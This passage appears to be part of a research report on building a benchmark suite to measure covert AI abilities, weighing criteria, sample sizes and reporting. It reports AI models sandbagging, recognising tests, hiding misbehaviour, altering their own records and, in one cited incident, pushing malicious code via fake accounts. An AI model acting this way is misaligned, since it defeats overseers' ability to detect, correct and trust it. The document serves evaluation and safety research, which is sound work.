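An incident becomes evidence only if somebody notices it, and incidents are easiest to notice when the model leaves a clear trail. Suppose models cause 100 incidents and hide their tracks well in 20 of them. If investigators find 90% of the other 80 incidents and 10% of the well-hidden ones, they will know of 74 incidents, only two of which (2.7%) involved skilled concealment. They could easily conclude that models almost never hide their misbehaviour well, when the true rate is 20%.

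Anthropic's disclosures show that finding incidents depends heavily on when and where somebody looks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR.

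Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is reassuring about incidents of this kind. But Claude did not review the other 98% or so of the transcripts, and the scan could only flag incidents that showed signs of internet access. A model could quietly do poor work on safety research without using the internet, so the scan could miss it.

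Gaps in monitoring can also last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. That gap was unrelated to misalignment, but a similar one in the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents would make its incident record look better than it should.

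METR's investigation at OpenAI was limited to three people working there for a total of six days. Their data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they had so much data that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An investigator writing in Planned Obsolescence called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. If no more such incidents come to light, that could be because the models have become safer or because they have become better at avoiding notice.

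In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that any claim to have found nothing concerning would be more credible. Rein adds that developers should treat the systems that record agents' actions as critical to security. If an agent can alter its own records, even a thorough search may not find what it did.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

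The elicitation experiments, the score patterns and the incidents all fit the view that models up to mid-2026 could not reliably carry out complex work in secret. Better prompts did not reveal a large hidden ability in Mythos Preview, its odd results have plausible innocent explanations, and agents with days to work and a motive to alter their records still left a lot of evidence. This agreement is some evidence for the view because the methods have different weaknesses. For example, a model that ignored every elicitation prompt might still reveal its ability in real use.

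A model that was good at both hiding its abilities and choosing when to use them would undermine all three checks, because it would resist better prompts, produce believable scores and stay out of the incident record. Agreement between the checks is therefore much better evidence against a clumsy sandbagger than against a skilled one. Training a secret into a copy of the model would add the most evidence, because it does not depend on the model cooperating with a test it can recognise.

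The evidence conflicts more over simple reasoning and over groups of agents. METR's preliminary results with reasoning turned off suggest that low scores on long, complex tasks do not carry over to short ones, and the coordination at OpenAI went well beyond anything a test of a single model would have shown. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of misbehaviour this severe, even though the model did not try to hide it. The behaviour emerged in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules, and the audits had never included an exercise like that.

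Low scores from newer models are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models could presumably still do harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. If the models recognise the tests, their low scores for covert ability are suspect too.

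## Choosing the abilities and assembling the suite

Models have more reason to sandbag on some tests than on others, so the incentive to sandbag is one criterion for choosing the tests in a suite. It can't be the only criterion, because a suite made up entirely of maths tests would give models little reason to sandbag but would miss most of what an assessor needs to know.

### Three uses of a capability score

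The choice of tests depends on how assessors will use the scores. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes three kinds of assessment that AI developers carry out. A relative assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability that experts believe is necessary for severe harm. A threat simulation simulates a large part of a harmful scenario from start to finish.

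The Forum had mainly weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the same three kinds of assessment exist for misalignment. In July 2026 Anthropic made a relative assessment of Claude Opus 5, comparing its alignment and covert capabilities with those of Fable 5, which the company had rated a very low alignment risk. DeepMind's inability argument is a bottleneck assessment, and hidden-task tests are small threat simulations.

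A relative assessment is cheap, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low a month after the Opus 5 comparison. Full threat simulations avoid this problem, but the Frontier Model Forum considers them too expensive to run on every model. A suite for comparing many models should therefore support the other two uses. It needs the same tests for every model and, for each ability, a score at which assessors should start to worry.

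### Seven criteria

The evidence so far suggests seven questions to ask about each ability:

- **Use:** How many organisations' assessments depend on it?
- **Need:** Would a misaligned model require it to cause severe harm or to stay hidden?
- **New information:** How much does it reveal that a general capability score does not?
- **Headroom:** Can the test still separate the best models, and will it for another generation or two?
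- **Objectivity:** Can evaluators score it without relying on anyone's opinion?
- **Honest effort:** Does the model have little to gain from a low score?
- **Publication:** Can evaluators publish the test without making models harder to oversee?

Several of these match what funders already ask for. In its 2025 call for better capability evaluations, the foundation Open Philanthropy required new benchmarks to be relevant to a catastrophic risk, measure what they claim to measure and be hard enough to resist saturation. It suggested tasks that take world-class experts days or more. The subjects it wanted covered included situational awareness, scheming and the ability to win in unfamiliar adversarial settings.

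A benchmark's headroom can disappear quickly. When FrontierMath came out in late 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 solved 25% (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *Safety by Measurement*).

The criterion of new information conflicts with the Forum's advice. For relative assessments, the Forum prefers benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about risky subjects without testing each one. That makes sense when a developer wants one test to stand in for many, but a general capability index already serves that purpose. If the suite reports such an index alongside its own results, its other tests should measure abilities that the index predicts poorly.

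NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic scoring can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. An evaluator who gave objectivity a high weight would drop tests of strategic judgement and keep adding maths tests.

### A worked selection

The table rates eight abilities from 0 (poor) to 3 (good) on each criterion. The weights are illustrative. Need counts three times and new information twice, because a test that fails on either would be of little help even if it worked well. The other criteria count once each, so the highest possible total is 30.

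| Ability | Use | Need (×3) | New information (×2) | Headroom | Objectivity | Honest effort | Publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Evaluation awareness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Secret keeping | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Long autonomous work | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Strategic judgement | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
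| Chain-of-thought control | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Choosing when to act | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Self-replication | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

The ratings for use follow the earlier tally, with 3 for four or more organisations, 2 for three and 1 for fewer. Evaluation awareness is part of situational awareness, so it gets the same rating for use. It also gets the top rating for need, because DeepMind argues that situational awareness is necessary for harmful scheming. Opaque reasoning and secret keeping get a 2 for need because a model might make up for weakness in one with strength in the other.

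The ratings for new information are the least certain because few models have taken the relevant tests. Long autonomous work gets a 1 because general capability already predicts most of the variation in time horizons. Secret keeping gets a 3 mainly because Mythos 5 gave itself away in hidden-task tests more often than the older Mythos Preview. If that difference came from a quirk of the monitor and the right rating were 2, secret keeping would fall to 19 points, tied with strategic judgement, but stay in the top six.

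The table has no row for sandbagging, although three organisations look for it, because sandbagging could distort any of the scores. Every test in the suite therefore has to include a check for it.

The six abilities with the highest totals go into the suite.

### One exclusion and one close call

Self-replication is the clearest ability to exclude, even though more organisations name it than name opaque reasoning. Most of Anthropic's pathways to harm don't require it, because a model can undermine safety research or plant weaknesses in code without copying itself. Self-replication is also a combination of other skills, mainly long autonomous work and computer security, and a detailed public test would also serve as practice material. Developers still need to test for it when they assess escape risk.

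The last spot was much harder to fill. Chain-of-thought control scored only one point higher than "choosing when to act", and raising the latter's need rating from 2 to 3 would reverse the order. That change would be easy to defend, since several pathways depend on when a model acts.

A weighted total is a poor way to choose abilities, because good ratings on some criteria can hide a fatal weakness on another. It is more useful to ask whether a test exists. Thomas Kwa's *Benchmark Readiness Level* proposes a scale from 1 to 9, modelled on the one NASA uses for technology. At level 3, researchers have observed the behaviour in artificial settings and made preliminary measurements that may have large flaws. At level 4, a benchmark exists, though it may measure somewhat different skills from the intended ones. Level 6 requires a high-validity benchmark that has been run on many leading models,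 and level 7 also requires reasonable attempts to detect sandbagging, such as fine-tuning.

On this scale, tests of the ability to choose when to act are at about level 3, because Anthropic has had to adapt other tests to measure it. Tests of chain-of-thought control are at level 4 or a little above, because CoT-Control already has published scores for many models. If the suite requires level 4, it includes chain-of-thought control, and a test for choosing when to act goes on a list of tests to develop. None of the six chosen abilities has a test at level 7.

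Because of this gap, low scores on all six would not show that a model lacks stealth as a whole, since it could still be good at waiting for the right moment. The suite's documentation should say this plainly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% stated which risks they left out.

### How the weights change the choice

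Numerical rankings of benchmarks can look more precise than they are. *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, an earlier ranking from November 2024, gave the concentration of power among AI developers an expected severity of 13 and a benchmark need of 130. A reader can't tell from these figures whether a severity of 12 or 20 would have been just as reasonable. Changing the weights gives some idea of how much the ranking depends on them.

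The next table applies three other sets of weights to the same ratings, each with a maximum score of 30. In the first, use counts four times and every other criterion once. In the second, objectivity, honest effort and publication count twice each and the rest once. In the third, only need (×5), new information (×3) and headroom (×2) count.

| Ability | Original weights | Use first | Practicality first | Need and information only |
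|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning | 25 | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| Evaluation awareness | 24 | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| Secret keeping | 21 | 17 | 19 | 25 |
| Long autonomous work | 20 | 24 | 23 | 15 |
| Strategic judgement | 19 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Chain-of-thought control | 17 | 16 | 20 | 15 |
| Choosing when to act | 16 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Self-replication | 13 | 16 | 15 | 10 |

Opaque reasoning, evaluation awareness and secret keeping stay in the top six under every set. Emphasising use brings self-replication into a three-way tie for fifth and sixth place. Ignoring practicality raises the ability to choose when to act to fourth place and leaves long autonomous work tied with chain-of-thought control for sixth.

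Evaluators who disagree about weights can therefore still agree on half of the suite. There is also good reason to develop a proper test of the ability to choose when to act, because it scores well in the last column and its low totals elsewhere are mostly due to the difficulty of measuring it.

### How many items each test needs

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different but equally good set of items would have given a somewhat different result. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the 95% confidence interval is

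p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

At a score of 50%, a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points either way with 200 items. With the 24 tasks of SHADE-Arena, it would extend about 20 points either way.

Comparing two models takes many more items, because both scores are uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items. In a simplified form it is

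n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ².

Here δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one item. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If the models answer different items and both score around 50%, each contributes a variance of 0.25, so V is 0.5. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points then takes about 1,570 items for each model.

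Giving both models the same items reduces V, because

V = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same items hard. Easy items that both pass and hard items that both fail then add no noise to the comparison. Suppose model A passes 100 of 200 items and model B passes 110. If they disagree on 50 items, with B winning 30 and A winning 20, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 20% of the time. If they disagree on only 20 items and B wins 15, that chance falls to about 4%. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can make this item-by-item comparison only if evaluators publish the result for each item.

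How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is about equal to the variance of a single model's score. At 50% accuracy, V is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, which halves the number of items to about 785.

Averaging several runs reduces V further. Part of V comes from the choice of items and part from the model giving different answers to the same item, and averaging shrinks only the second part. On MATH500, a maths benchmark, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half of that from varying answers. If it is exactly half, the variance from the items is a quarter of that from the answers, so a V of 0.25 divides into 0.05 from the items and 0.20 from the answers. Averaging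 five runs cuts the 0.20 to 0.04, so V falls to 0.09.

| Design | Items needed to detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|
| Different items for each model, one run | 1,570 per model |
| Same items, one run | 785 |
| Same items, five runs | 283 |
| Same items, ten runs | 220 |

Running 283 items five times each takes 1,415 runs per model, more than the 785 needed if each item is run once. The repetition is still worthwhile when items take a lot of work to write but little compute to run, as with short reasoning problems. Long agent tasks take a lot of both, so evaluators will have to accept wider margins of error. The MATH500 ratio may not hold for other abilities, so evaluators should measure it in a pilot.

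Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on detecting a 3-point difference. His example uses V = 1/9, but its assumptions give V = 1/12, which lowers the number of questions needed to about 730.

All these numbers assume independent items. Hidden tasks often share a simulated office or code base, so, like related models, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 200 tasks come in groups of ten and results within a group correlate at 0.5, they carry as much information as 36 independent tasks, and the margin grows from 7 points to 16. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40–60% too small. If the standard error is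 50% too small, a reported margin of 7 points should be 14.

### Specifying the suite

With the six abilities chosen, the suite could look like this:

| Ability | Test | Result to report | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning | New maths and planning problems, answered immediately, with and without filler | 50% and 90% time horizons | Timed human solutions |
| Evaluation awareness | Matched transcripts from tests and real use, plus questions about each test's purpose | AUC; accuracy about the purpose | People judging the same transcripts |
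| Secret keeping | A password, with a fixed mix of turns; hidden tasks with three fixed monitors | Share of passwords kept after 20 and 120 turns; completion and detection rates | Older reference model; people for the hidden tasks |
| Long autonomous work | Software and research tasks lasting from minutes to weeks | 50% and 80% time horizons; cheating rate | Professionals' working times |
| Strategic judgement | Rating arguments; choosing between research proposals | Agreement with experts on each | Agreement among experts |
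| Chain-of-thought control | Harmless instructions about wording, at a fixed length of reasoning | Share followed, by type of instruction | Older reference model |

Human baselines let evaluators compare models with people as well as with each other, but they don't suit every test. A person can easily keep a password secret by thinking about it silently, so human performance is a useless standard for the password test. An older model that evaluators rerun each time is a better baseline for that test. Where human baselines make sense, they need enough participants to be statistically sound.

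The suite can keep elicitation fixed while letting prompts differ between models. It would give every model one standard prompt and the same budget for finding a better one, and the evaluator would report both results. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to score outputs the same way, but to let prompts vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

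Evaluators must not tune prompts on the same items they use to report results. NAAIMES calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With only 200 items in total, that would leave 40 to 60 for the result, with a margin of error of 13 to 16 percentage points. NAAIMES adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage. Evaluators could therefore keep at least 200 items for reporting and write a smaller, separate set for tuning.

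**Private items** guard against models having seen the answers. Open Philanthropy asked benchmark developers to hold back a representative private set and measure the gap between public and private scores. If a model scored 70% on 200 public items and 55% on 200 private ones of equal difficulty, the gap would be 15 points with a margin of error of about 9, which is good evidence of contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government precedent for blind testing, in which the US standards agency tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text.

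Evaluators need to repeat runs even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make a model choose its most likely output, because the provider's computers can still introduce variation. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a mistake because it changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. As Yu and colleagues recommend, evaluators should also report each result with the exact model version, access date, settings, prompts and version of any judging model. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test.

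### A profile or a single index

An evaluator could publish six scores for each model or combine them into one index. An index is easier to follow over time and less noisy. If six independent scores each have a margin of error of 7 points, their average has a margin of about 3.

Averaging ability scores treats strength in one ability as making up for weakness in another to the same degree in every case. Suppose model X scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, while model Y scores 50% on both, so their averages are equal. Suppose also that the scores are independent chances of success. If hiding a plan requires both abilities, X succeeds 9% of the time and Y 25%. If either ability is enough, X succeeds 91% of the time and Y 75%. Which model is more worrying therefore depends on the plan, and an assessor who sees only the average can't tell.

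Yu and colleagues similarly criticise HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. Grey and Segerie argue that abilities which look manageable one at a time can be dangerous in combination. Multiplying scores, as Huang and colleagues did, works when every ability is necessary but fails when one can substitute for another. Opaque reasoning and secret keeping can partly replace each other, so no simple formula fits all six abilities.

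A profile also lets evaluators compare some models without choosing weights. If a new model is no better than an accepted older one on any of the six abilities, it is no more capable under any sensible weighting. This is the most defensible form of relative assessment, but it requires evidence that no ability has risen, and failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence of that. With 200 different items for each model, an evaluator would miss a real increase of 10 points almost half the time. A better approach is to decide in advance how large an increase would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes an increase that large.

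Comparing models on six scores instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm. If two models were identical, at least one of six independent comparisons would come out significant about 26% of the time. Long rankings raise the chance further because they involve more comparisons. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The suite should therefore group models when the data cannot separate them.

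The profile should be the main result. An index can supplement it for tracking trends if the index's weights are public, but a decision about a particular model should not depend on the index.

### Whether to measure behaviour instead

Some safety researchers think this effort would be better spent on measuring how models behave. They argue that capabilities will keep rising whatever evaluators do, while developers can change a model's behaviour, and a public ranking of the worst-behaved models gives them a reason to. Companies already pay for capability tests, and better tests may speed up capability research.

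The objection holds for long autonomous work, which developers have strong commercial reasons to measure, so outside evaluators should reuse existing results where they can. It is much weaker for evaluation awareness and secret keeping, because a developer gains little from publishing a high score on either.

These abilities also affect how behavioural results should be interpreted. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases where it suspects nothing and never where it suspects a test. With suspicion in 29% of tests, the measured rate would be about 3.6%, fairly close to 5%. If suspicion rose to 96% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.2%, or about one case in 500 tests, and the model would look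 much safer to an evaluator who measured only behaviour.

Capability scores are most valuable when behavioural tests find no misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves openly and often, its behaviour is enough to show that something is wrong, and the scores only help to estimate the damage it could do. Most new scenarios should therefore go into behavioural testing, with a small and stable capability suite to help interpret the results.

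### When a published test becomes a target

A test of concealment could also make the problem worse. Its items may end up in training data and teach models what evaluators look for. A developer that wants good publicity might train for low scores, and the model might find it easiest to learn to fail this test while keeping the ability. But developers also have some reason to preserve the ability, because customers want models that can keep information confidential.

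Evaluators can publish descriptions, scores and a few harmless examples, and keep the remaining items and the monitors private. This protects the items but does not stop a developer with access from optimising against the results. Anthropic describes a useful rule in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. It does not use its outer layer of oversight (monitoring during training, audits and monitoring in deployment) to develop fixes, just as researchers hold back a test set. When this layer reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a separate, simple evaluation that recreates it, tests fixes on that evaluation, and trains on a third set of data that resembles neither. The suite should be part of the outer layer.

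Choosing between models by their scores biases the chosen model's score, even without training on the suite. If a developer tested 20 equally capable versions of a model on 200 items and released the one with the lowest score for secret keeping, that score would on average be about 6.6 points too low by chance. An outside body could prevent this by testing only the version the developer has already chosen, on private items the developer has not used.

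Private tests are harder for outsiders to criticise. Evaluators can reduce this problem by replacing part of the private set with each generation of models and publishing the retired items, except those that would help a model hide its actions. Most items that test secret keeping and hidden tasks may fall under that exception, so independent reviewers would need confidential access to them.
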